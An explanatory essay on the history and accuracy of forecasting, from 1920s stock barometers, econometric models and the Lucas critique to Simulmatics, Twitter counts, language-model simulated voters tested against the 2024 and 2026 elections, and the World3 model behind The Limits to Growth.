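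Escañuela Romana (2018) disagrees in *Did Harvard barometers allow for the prediction of the 1929 Stock market*, arguing that the curves up to August 1929, with methods available then, allowed a forecast of the fall in speculation. This is a backtest, so it is weak evidence that a forecaster in 1929 would have picked the right method. Friedman notes in *Business Barometers* that Roger Babson, whose system was cruder than Harvard's or Yale's, did predict the crash. But Babson said in September 1929 that he was repeating his warning of the previous two years, and anyone who had sold their shares after the first warning would have missed most of the boom.

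Alfred Cowles, an investor who subscribed to several forecasting services, examined 45 professional agencies in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). The shares that 16 financial services recommended did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year. For 24 publications that forecast the whole market, he calculated what an investor would have earned by following each one from 1928 to mid-1932, and compared the results with those of imaginary forecasters whose advice he drew at random from a shuffled pack of cards. The best real records were little better than the best random ones. His methods had faults. He did not adjust for risk when he judged one well-known theory of market trends, as Dimand and Veloce explain in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, and in 1944 he accepted that one forecaster's long success was more than luck. Still, comparing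 forecasters with chance was a great improvement on relying on their advertisements, which mentioned only the successes.

### Equations instead of curves

An econometric model is a set of equations that describe how parts of an economy affect one another, with coefficients that economists estimate from past data. A very small one has two:

C = 20 + 0.6Y

Y = C + 60

Y is national income and C is household spending. The 60 is investment and government spending, which the forecaster has to estimate separately. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 80/0.4 = 200. The model can also produce scenarios. If the government spends 4 more, income rises by 10, because households spend 60% of any extra income, and that spending becomes someone else's income.

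The same feedback magnifies mistakes. If households spend 65% of extra income rather than 60%, income is 80/0.35, or about 229, so an error of 0.05 in one coefficient makes the forecast 29 too low.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first model of this kind for a whole country, the Netherlands, in 1936. The League of Nations then hired him to test theories of the business cycle against statistics. Keynes (1939), in *Official Papers*, reviewed the first volume of this work and doubted that the method suited the problem. He argued that it measures the strength of each cause correctly only if the economist lists every important cause beforehand and can measure them all, which rules out expectations, politics and inventions. The causes must also be independent of one another, yet Tinbergen explained investment by profits, which depend partly on investment. Keynes found it "ridiculous"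 to assume that every effect is proportional to its cause. He also objected that Tinbergen's trend for the American figures depended on an arbitrary choice of dates. Tinbergen drew a straight line from 1919, a boom year, to 1933, a slump year, so his trend fell by 20%, even though the 1920s were prosperous. If he had stopped in 1929, the line would have risen sharply.

Keynes's most important objection for forecasting was that Tinbergen's method works only if surrounding conditions stay the same. He suggested that Tinbergen split his forty years of pre-war data into shorter periods and check whether each gave similar coefficients, because only then would there be grounds for projecting them into the future. In a rejoinder the next year, Keynes called the method "statistical alchemy", but added that Newton had played with alchemy too and that Tinbergen should continue.

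Keynes asked for too much when he demanded a complete list of causes. A government planning a tax cut needs such a list more than a forecaster does. His test of stability matters to both, but more than thirty years passed before anyone applied it thoroughly to the large models.

### The comparisons of 1972

By the 1960s computers could handle dozens of equations at once. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) describes how economists at the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania built one of the best-known American models between 1966 and 1970. It had about 65 to 70 equations for the behaviour of households, banks and firms. Graduate students often wrote a block of equations each, and nobody could be sure the blocks would work together. The team counted it a major achievement when they ran the model eight years ahead and its figures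 did not explode.

Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, tested whether any of seven such models forecast better than a "purely mechanical" scheme containing no economics, for which he used autoregressions. The builders had used different data and periods, so he re-estimated all seven models on one set of data and had them forecast later quarters not used in the estimation. He gave the models the true values of the outside quantities, the equivalent of the 60 in the example.

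The autoregressions had the smallest error for 18 of the 33 quantities in Cooper's summary, even though each was compared with the best of several models. They were the most accurate for almost all prices and interest rates and for about 90% of the income side of the national accounts, which covers wages, profits and taxes. For unemployment, the autoregression's average squared error was 0.02, against 0.71 for the best of the large models. The large models did better on spending, and one of them gave the best forecasts of real national output. Cooper also ran a version of Keynes's test and found that most of the equations had changed between the two periods.

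*The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared the Federal Reserve's model with simple equations that forecast each variable from its own past values. The large model fitted the quarters used to build it more closely, but the simple equations forecast later quarters more accurately overall.

Overfitting and feedback between equations are part of the explanation. A third reason is that simple forecasts adjust more easily to a lasting change. Say households in the small model become permanently more cautious, and income falls from 200 to 190. An autoregression like the one for 1929 starts its next forecast from 190, but the two equations keep giving 200 until somebody changes them.

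Professional modellers did change them. If households kept spending less than the equation implied, the forecaster would lower the 20 to 16, which brings the answer to 190. Critics called this fudging. Cooper's test did not allow it, so it evaluated the equations alone, not the forecasts that firms sold. According to Backhouse and Cherrier, the firms' adjusted forecasts, which relied on guesses about the outside quantities, were more accurate than unadjusted runs with the true values. Customers were paying largely for the economists' judgement. Forecasting companies could accept that, but the economist Karl Brunner objected that forecasts needing so much adjustment were no evidence for the theory in the equations or their policy implications.

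### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, and the data seemed to support them. Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* explains how such a relationship can be real and well measured but still useless as a guide to policy.

Suppose that inflation, in per cent, follows this rule:

inflation = expected inflation − (unemployment − 6)

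Unemployment tends towards 6%, and it drops below that only when inflation is higher than people expected, for instance because firms see their prices rising before wages catch up. For years the government keeps inflation around 2%, so everyone expects 2%. The rule then reduces to

inflation = 8 − unemployment

In some years unemployment is 5% and inflation is 3%, and in others unemployment is 7% and inflation is 1%. An economist who hasn't considered expectations fits a line to these data, and the equation forecasts them well.

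The government now uses the equation to set policy and chooses 4% inflation, expecting 4% unemployment. This works in the first year because people still expect 2% inflation. Then workers ask for raises that cover 4% inflation, firms plan for it, and the equation becomes inflation = 10 − unemployment. At 4% inflation, unemployment is back at 6%, two percentage points higher than the old equation predicts. To hold unemployment at 4%, the government would have to surprise people again with 6% inflation, and then 8%. If people had believed the new policy when it was announced, unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

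Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made this argument about unemployment in the late 1960s. McNees told a Boston Fed conference in 1978 that their idea had gained ground because it could account for the figures of 1970 and 1972 without special explanations. In 1961, American unemployment was 6.7% and inflation was 1%. In 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9%. Lucas extended the argument to consumption and investment. A model's coefficients sum up how people behaved under past policies, and a new policy gives people reasons to behave differently. A forecaster can repair the equation by changing the 8 to a 10, but only after seeing the error, and the repair doesn't show how people will respond to the next policy.

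The builders of the large models did not accept that the critique had discredited their work. Oil prices had quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised inflation whatever people expected, and McNees describes how the builders responded by working on supply, government policy and international trade. Expectations matter more in some cases than in others, so the critique identifies a possible source of error but not its size. The Federal Reserve kept its model until 1995 and then replaced it with one that let users choose among several assumptions about expectations. The critique also can't explain the 1972 results, because Cooper's data ended in 1965, before the great inflation.

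Other economists built models from the decisions of households and firms that look ahead, hoping the models would still hold when policy changed. These models did not greatly improve forecasts. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that a standard model of this type forecast American inflation and growth very poorly, and that statistical methods and the Federal Reserve's staff did as badly.

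### When a forecast changes the result

People can react to a forecast, as Crum feared, just as Lucas's workers react to a policy. The sociologist Robert Merton named one form of this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, customers of a sound bank hear that it is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another. It can also distort the data used to test it. For example, police who patrol where a forecast directs them record more crime there.

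Two 1954 papers showed that a published forecast about society can be correct even if the public reacts to it, which some people had thought impossible. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with elections, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, dealt with markets.

Suppose that a candidate would get 40% of the vote if the published forecast gave her nothing, and that each point in the forecast wins her another quarter of a point from voters who like to back a winner. If the pollster publishes p, the result is 40 + 0.25p. Publishing 40 produces 50, and publishing 50 produces 52.5. The forecast that comes true is the one for which

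p = 40 + 0.25p, so p = 40/0.75 ≈ 53.3

To be right, the pollster has to publish 53.3%, and then 53.3% will vote for her. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that, under quite general conditions, some forecast will still be correct after it is published. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100, the curve of results starts at or above zero on the left and ends at or below 100 on the right. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast.

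The proof assumes that the vote never jumps as the forecast changes. If voters give the candidate 55% whenever the forecast is 50% or less, but relax and give her only 45% whenever it is higher, no published forecast can come true. The pollster must also know how people will react. If each point in the forecast adds 0.35 points to her vote instead of the 0.25 the pollster assumed, a published forecast of 53.3% leads to a vote of 58.7%. That reaction is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the election without the forecasts voters saw.

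In Merton's bank example, a forecast that the bank will fail comes true if the customers believe it, and so does a forecast that the bank is safe. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose which to publish. Crum would have faced the same problem if he was right about the service's influence, but a newsletter probably had less influence on the American economy than a rumour has on a bank.

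### The record on recessions

Users of economic forecasts most want advance warning of recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, 2018) compared the average forecasts of private economists with what happened in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. There were 153 recessions, about one per country per decade, and the average forecast had predicted five of them by April of the year before. Forecasters did cut their figures as a recession approached, but too slowly, and they underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. Official forecasts, such as those of the International Monetary Fund, were nearly identical to private ones. In 2019, Andrew Brigden of the consultancy Fathom updated the count for the Fund and found that, of 469 downturns since 1988, it had forecast four by the spring of the year before and 111 by the spring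 of the same year.

Self-defeating forecasts do not explain these misses, because the recessions happened without warnings. A warning that led a government to prevent a recession would be recorded as a false alarm. Rarity is a better explanation, since a forecaster who wants to minimise the average error will seldom publish a negative number for an event with a base rate of one in ten. Forecasters may also be slow to revise a figure they have defended in public, which fits the study's finding that they missed strong booms as well.

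Forecasters who did predict a recession could be just as wrong. In October 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation, Bloomberg's economists put the probability of an American recession within a year at 100%. The average among economists in a Wall Street Journal survey that month was 63%. No recession came. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), Bloomberg's forecast gets 1 and the survey's gets 0.40. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

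### Machine learning and nowcasts

Statistical machine learning lets economists use hundreds of data series without choosing the equations by hand. One such method, the random forest, averages many decision trees, each of which sorts past months by yes-or-no questions such as whether interest rates were rising. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues found that random forests forecast American inflation better than the usual simple methods between 1990 and 2015, with average squared errors up to 30% smaller.

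Machine learning has done less well in tests at central banks. In *Forecasting UK Inflation Bottom Up*, Andreas Joseph and colleagues at the Bank of England used the prices of hundreds of separate items to forecast inflation. An autoregression was hard to beat overall. The best alternative was ridge regression, a linear equation with a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting, and it helped most when inflation was unusually high or low. More flexible machine learning methods did relatively poorly. At the European Central Bank, Michele Lenza and colleagues (2023) found in *Density Forecasts of Inflation* that a type of random forest was about as good as the bank's best linear methods and surveys of experts. Its central forecasts also moved closely with the bank's published ones, which include staff judgement, so the method had apparently learned from data some of what forecasters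 used to add by hand.

These gains are small compared with those in weather forecasting, partly because there is less data. Sixty years of quarterly figures give 240 observations, and the economy was changing throughout. Language models, which now forecast inflation and growth too, can draw on far more data in the form of text, but that text describes the same few recessions.

Economists forecast best when the event has already happened. The United States publishes its first official figure for a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about four weeks after the quarter ends, but monthly figures for jobs, retail sales, factory output and building come out well before then. A nowcast uses past data to work out what each of these figures implies for GDP, and updates the estimate with every release. *Now-Casting and the Real-Time Data Flow* (Marta Bańbura and colleagues, 2013) reports that professional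 and statistical forecasts of growth clearly beat the assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, above all for the current quarter.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow nowcast estimates the components of GDP one by one and adds them up, much as the official statisticians do. Its last estimate before each release has typically missed the first official figure for annualized growth by about 0.8 percentage points. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the country, its last estimate was a fall of 32.1%, and the first official figure was a fall of 32.9%. Nobody could have predicted that number in January from the patterns of earlier recessions, but by July the monthly data already included the lost jobs and sales.

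## Can simulated voters stand in for real ones?

Campaign managers have polls, but a national poll of 1,500 people reaches only a handful of, say, Catholic Republican women in Midwestern cities, too few to show how that group will vote. It also can't show how they would vote after a speech the candidate hasn't given yet. In 1959 a New York company set out to predict both by computer.

### The Simulmatics Corporation

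Edward Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded the Simulmatics Corporation with a group of social scientists that included Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. The founders thought they had "the A-bomb of the social sciences", according to the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* (2020). Pool's team took old Gallup and Roper surveys of more than 100,000 people and sorted the respondents into 480 voter types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", with an average of about 200 respondents per type. The team also grouped the survey questions into 52 issues, such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb, and tabulated how each type had answered on each issue.

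To estimate a state's vote, the computer multiplied each type's share of the state's electorate, w, by the fraction of that type who would vote Democratic, p, and added up the results:

state vote = Σ w × p

The team assumed that each voter type behaved the same way in every state of its region, so in the simulation Ohio and Iowa differed only in their mix of types.

This reproduces how people voted in the past. To simulate a new situation, the team added rules for cross-pressured voters, whose loyalties pull them in opposite directions. In August 1960 it simulated an election in which the Catholicism of John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, had become a bitter issue. The rules moved some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy and moved Protestant Democrats who objected to a Catholic president away from him. The table below shows the effect of similar rules in two imaginary states where everyone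 normally votes for their own party. One in five Protestant Democrats leaves Kennedy, and one in three Catholic Republicans joins him.

| | Mostly Protestant state | Half-Catholic state |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 40% | 25% |
| Catholic Democrats | 10% | 25% |
| Protestant Republicans | 40% | 25% |
| Catholic Republicans | 10% | 25% |
| Usual Democratic vote | 50% | 50% |
| Lost over religion | −8 | −5 |
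| Gained over religion | +3.3 | +8.3 |
| Kennedy's vote | 45.3% | 53.3% |

Because presidential elections are decided state by state, a candidate could lose votes overall on this issue and still gain from it. But the fractions matter a great deal, and the team had to choose the rules itself, much as economic forecasters adjusted their equations by hand.

Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson reported in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961) that the correlation between the simulated and the real Kennedy vote across the Northern states was 0.82. That is impressive, given that none of the survey data was more recent than October 1958. But a correlation shows only whether the states came out in roughly the right order and proportion, so it would still have been 0.82 if the simulation had added ten points to Kennedy's share in every state. Past election results alone would also have given some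 of the fit, since states that lean Democratic in one election usually do so in the next. The simulation itself relied on past voting. *Election Simulation* (1965) notes that the simulation's rule for Protestant Republicans started from 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide, and so built in an attraction to Nixon.

The company gave Kennedy's campaign a report on Black voters in Northern cities and, in late August, reports on the candidates' images, foreign affairs and the religious issue. It advised Kennedy to take a strong position on civil rights and talk openly about his religion, because a backlash against Catholics would win him the votes of people who disliked prejudice. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the verdict on his Catholicism: "The net worst has been done".

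Kennedy did both things and won narrowly. Shortly afterwards, Thomas Morgan described the "People Machine" in Harper's Magazine, and newspapers across the country repeated the story that a computer had run the campaign. Although Morgan was the company's publicist, he wrote that the simulation had perhaps given some psychological support to strategists who already agreed with it, according to Digital Trends' *The birth of big data*.

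The company's later work went worse. The New York Times hired it to interpret the returns on election night in 1962, a nowcast, and a post-mortem called the collaboration "a completely disorganised shambles". Simulmatics then moved into counterinsurgency research for the Pentagon. In 1967 the company had 50 staff in Saigon, and most of its income of about a million dollars came from Vietnam, according to the New York Journal of Books review of *If Then*. Vietnamese interviewers pointed out that its researchers' long English questionnaires made little sense in translation. The company also claimed that it could predict riots, but one it forecast for 11 p.m. on a Sunday did not happen, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *If Then*. Simulmatics went bankrupt in August 1970.

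In *IF THEN*, the historian Jill Lepore describes the Simulmatics scientists as "the long-dead grandfathers of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk". Reviewing the book for the New York Times, Mnookin (2020), in *Before Google and Facebook*, objected that Simulmatics failed at almost everything it tried, so it cannot have had the role that Lepore gives it. Stephen Schlesinger, whose father worked for Kennedy, wrote that the campaign was shrewd enough to adopt the same tactics without the company's advice. Lepore agrees that Simulmatics failed. She is convincing that it had the same ambition as today's advertising and prediction firms, but that doesn't mean they got it from Simulmatics. The company's influence on scholars is easier to trace. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) reports that many studies credit Pool's election model as the starting point for simulation in political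 science, although few researchers cite it now.

### Counting tweets

Around 2010, researchers hoped to do without both pollsters and simulations, because millions of people were now writing about politics in public. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues collected about 104,000 tweets that mentioned parties or politicians before the 2009 German election. Each party's share of the mentions differed from its share of the vote by an average of 1.65 percentage points. The polls were only slightly closer.

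Andreas Jungherr and colleagues repeated the count in 2012 and found that the result depended on choices nobody could have justified beforehand. Tumasjan's team had counted mentions only of parties already in parliament. When Jungherr's team included the Pirate Party, a small party of internet activists, it had the most mentions but won 2% of the vote. The error also changed with the count's start and end dates.

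Daniel Gayo-Avello, a Spanish computer scientist, studied the 2010 American congressional races with Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj. The candidate with more Twitter mentions won about half the time, which is no better than chance, and predicting that the incumbent will win is usually far more accurate. Gayo-Avello compared the method to the Literary Digest poll of 1936, which collected more than two million ballots but predicted the wrong winner. Twitter users were younger and more urban than voters, and a tweet that mentions a politician may be an insult.

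Newer work tries to correct for who is online. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* uses a language model to label the likely age, sex and vote of social media users from their accounts before the 2020 US election. The researchers then weight the users to match the electorate and add a correction for remaining bias. The result is closer to an ordinary poll of an unrepresentative sample, and each opinion still comes from a real person.

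### How a language model answers a poll

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. If the text describes a 58-year-old churchgoing Republican from Ohio and ends with "In 2020 I voted for", the probabilities of "Trump" and "Biden" can serve as the p in the Simulmatics formula, and the w comes from the census. Researchers call this silicon sampling, and *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review of such work, begins with the 480 voter types. Simulmatics calculated p from the recorded answers of particular people, while a language model derives it from patterns in a very large amount of text, which may or may not include such people.

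Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the records of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions. The votes GPT-3 predicted from these descriptions matched the real ones about 90% of the time. But the descriptions included party and ideology. In the 2020 exit poll, 94% of Democrats and 94% of Republicans voted for their own party's candidate, so a rule based only on party would have been nearly as accurate.

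Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the short profile with a long interview. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered surveys as each person would, using the full transcript of their interview. On a large general survey, its answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers, so the study divided 69 by 81 to get its main figure of 85%. Models given only a demographic profile scored 71% on the same scale.

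Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of experiments rather than people's opinions. They used 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants, in which some people had read a message and others had not. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so those results could not have been in its training data. GPT-4 did tend to overestimate the size of the effects. One likely reason for the high correlation is that an effect is a difference between two groups. If the model makes everybody five points too liberal, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one group from the other, but it would remain in an election forecast.

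Other studies let simulated people interact. In an earlier one, Park's team put 25 of them in a small virtual town and gave one the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of them knew about the party, and five turned up. The behaviour was believable, but there was no real town to compare it with. Interaction also makes forecasting harder, because when one person is simulated wrongly, the others react to the mistake. Aaru, a company that sells simulated populations, nevertheless promised in 2024 that "within two years, we will simulate the entire globe".

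### What goes wrong

A simulated poll can have as many respondents as its maker is willing to pay for, which makes it look more precise than it is. The margin of error of a random sample is about three points with 1,000 people and about 0.3 with 100,000. But if the model's answers are six points off, they stay six points off at either size. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) illustrates the problem with ratings of politicians and groups that GPT-3.5 produced for 33 questions in the 2020 American National Election Studies. When the usual ranges of uncertainty were calculated as if real people had answered, they contained the true average for one of the 33 questions.

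Simulated people also resemble one another too much. If 70% of a voter type supports a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer will produce 100% support. Asking the model for a probability instead of an answer helps, but the probability can still be wrong. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

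Simulated answers are least accurate for subgroups, which are the main reason for wanting a bigger sample. Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the matter, has published a series of tests. In 2025, its simulated figures for approval of President Trump and for the congressional vote missed the real ones by between 4 and 23 points, depending on the model, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). On disapproval of Trump, the error reached 15 points for Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders. A later report in the series, Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), found an error of 6.6 points for the whole sample but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. *Distributional Validity of a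 Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), by contrast, cites a comparison in which models overstated how well identity predicts attitudes, which produces stereotypes. Since models shrink group differences in some studies and exaggerate them in others, no single correction will work for all of them. In Singapore, according to a study discussed in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

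Small changes in the question can also change the answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American voters and found severe sensitivity to the wording of prompts. Human respondents react to wording too, but a pollster using simulated voters also has to choose a model. Better models have not removed these problems so far. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe tests by Verasight in which switching to GPT-5 and supplying more information about each person did not reliably improve accuracy.

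Companies that sell simulations reply that academics use crude versions. Ben Warner, co-founder of one such company, Electric Twin, told the election newsletter Silver Bulletin that his firm averages several predictions for each simulated person, using different models and prompts. He also showed the newsletter a comparison in which this approach beat a published academic method. That is plausible, since averaging usually helps. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of simulation, argues more modestly that simulation is already good enough for pilot studies and exploration. A researcher who uses a model to choose which five of 50 messages to test on people loses little if the model is wrong.

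### Tests against real votes

Most of these studies compare simulated answers with surveys that may have been covered in the model's training data. A good score can then come from memory, a worse version of the usual problem with backtests. Testing the model on an election that has not happened yet avoids this problem.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru fed its simulated voters the news that real people like them would be likely to read. On 2 November it gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, and two days later it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. She lost all four. Silver Bulletin's own poll-based model gave her a 48.2% chance on 2 November. Aaru's Brier score was 0.26 and Silver Bulletin's was 0.23, so both did about as well as a coin flip, and one close election can't show which is better.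 Cameron Fink, Aaru's co-founder, said that the results were within the margin of error, but a margin of error has no meaning for simulated people. Fink had also predicted that traditional polls would be gone by the next general election. Most of the clients the company now talks about are businesses such as McDonald's.

The midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a better test, because forecasters could record their predictions for many races in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* drew 1,000 profiles for each of 14 states, matched to the 2024 result and to current party loyalties, and had a GPT-6 model estimate how each profile would vote. It made these forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

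| 14 Senate races | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the other two, since the squared error is the squared lean plus the squared scatter around it. Polls did slightly better than the simulated voters on every row, but 14 races is a small sample. The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right but made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

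Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated the national vote for the House of Representatives in the same elections. They gave each simulated voter a biography, memories of major events and, for some, recent news. The simulation gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average, and they concluded that the method leans left. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, put the Democrats on course to win by about 14 points and blamed most of the polls' miss on pollsters' guesses about who would vote. By that estimate, the simulation was nearly five points too Democratic and the polls about five points too Republican. That is a respectable result for a simulation, but Verasight's was too Republican in the same month, so someone who had only the two simulations would not have known which way to correct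 them.

Both simulations also used polls indirectly. One took party loyalties from real surveys, and the other drew on recent political news, much of which reports polls. An informal experiment suggests how much this matters. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots forecast the result two weeks beforehand. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate when they had access to polls and betting markets, but six predicted that the Republicans would keep it when they did not.

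Nate Silver, who founded Silver Bulletin, argues that a simulation can make a reasonable guess at what a hard-to-reach voter would say, such as a young Black man who voted for Trump, but will miss changes in such voters' views. As AI makes the statistics cheaper, he expects original data to become more valuable. Warner, who sells simulations, comes close to agreeing. He thinks his system would help a campaign estimate turnout, but told Silver Bulletin that he would "probably say no" if asked whether other data sources are more accurate than asking people how they will vote.

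## Was The Limits to Growth right?

A simulation of voters can be checked against an election within weeks, but a simulation of the whole world takes much longer. The most famous one, World3, covers 1900 to 2100 and produced the results in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that sold ten million copies. The book concluded that if existing trends continued, growth in population and industry would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline. The 54 years since are enough to check some of the model's results, but not the main one.

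### From factories to the whole world

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) describes how Forrester moved to MIT's business school in 1956 and applied ideas from control engineering to companies. For example, he attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He called the method system dynamics and later used it to study cities. The Chilean team that built Cybersyn's economic simulator also used it.

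In 1970 Forrester went to a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials concerned with global problems. On the flight home he sketched a model of the world, which became World2. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built the larger World3 for the Club. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers.

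A system dynamics model consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the number of people alive. A flow changes a stock, as births and deaths change a population. The computer updates every stock with the same sum:

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The flows also depend on the stocks, which creates feedback. At 7% interest, a bank account earns more each year because the balance is larger, growing from $100 to $107 and then $114.49. This is positive feedback, and it produces exponential growth. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, pushes a stock back towards some level.

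Delays make negative feedback unreliable. Meadows and colleagues modelled a worldwide phase-out of the insecticide DDT from 1970 to 2000. In the model, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Anyone who waited for the harm to appear before acting would face many more years of it. If a stock grows quickly and the signal to stop comes late, it can pass the level its surroundings can support and then fall. Meadows and colleagues called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

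### What World3 contains

World3 has five main quantities: population, capital (factories, machines and equipment), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two of them, population and capital, are driven by positive feedback. More people have more children, who become parents after about fifteen years, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories.

The other three quantities hold growth back. As mines run down, extracting the same amount of metal or fuel takes more capital. Food production needs fertiliser and other industrial products, as well as land, which is limited. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay.

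In what Meadows and colleagues called the standard run, which assumes no great change in how people behave, these links produce a collapse. Industry grows and uses up resources. Extraction takes a growing share of capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out machines. Once investment falls below wear and tear, industry shrinks, and farms and hospitals lose the supplies they depend on. The population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then hunger and poor health care drive up the death rate.

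The model is both complicated and crude. Hayes counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values. Yet the model treats coal, iron and diamonds as a single "resource" and all long-lived pollutants as a single "pollution", and it doesn't divide the world into countries. Some of the links between variables were guesses. Nobody knew how worldwide pollution affected how long people live, so the team drew a curve on which ten times as much pollution had almost no effect and a hundred times as much had a large one. They tried other curves, and the general pattern stayed the same.

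### The arithmetic of growth

Much of the book's force came from a simple calculation. Suppose the world has enough of some resource to last s years at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate r, the total used after t years is (e^(rt) − 1)/r, counted in years of today's use. Setting this equal to s and solving for t gives

t = ln(rs + 1)/r

The standard run began with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 2% a year, that supply lasts ln(6)/0.02, or about 90 years, and a larger supply adds surprisingly few years.

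| Supply at today's rate of use | How long it lasts if use grows 2% a year |
|---|---|
| 250 years | 90 years |
| 500 years | 120 years |
| 1,000 years | 152 years |

Meadows and colleagues used chromium as their example. Known reserves would last 420 years at a constant rate of use, but 95 years if use kept growing by 2.6% a year. With the same growth, five times the known reserves would last 154 years.

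The formula is correct, but it needs a figure for the supply, and known reserves are a poor one because they include only what companies have found and can mine at a profit. By the same formula, the copper reserves known in 1970 would have lasted 21 years. Miners have since produced more than twice the 1970 reserves, and the US Geological Survey now estimates copper reserves at about three times the 1970 figure.

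### One collapse after another

Meadows and colleagues changed the assumptions of the standard run to see whether the collapse would still happen. They added technical improvements one after another, most of them starting in the simulated year 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, which cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
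| Also a cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| Also twice the harvest per hectare | Pollution |
| Also birth control that works perfectly | Shortages of food and resources, and pollution, all at once |

The run that avoided collapse combined technical changes with an end to growth. Births equalled deaths from 1975, and investment only replaced worn-out capital from 1990. Average income settled at about half the American level of the time. A gentler version of these policies still gave a tolerable result if it began in 1975, but resources were severely depleted if it began in 2000.

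According to *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), this design contains a political judgement, since avoiding collapse requires the whole world to coordinate limits on population, capital and pollution. Meadows and colleagues partly admitted this, writing that anyone who calls one run better than another is applying personal values. But the need for worldwide coordination comes from the assumption that technology improves in single steps while growth continues, which critics attacked from the start.

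### Was it a forecast?

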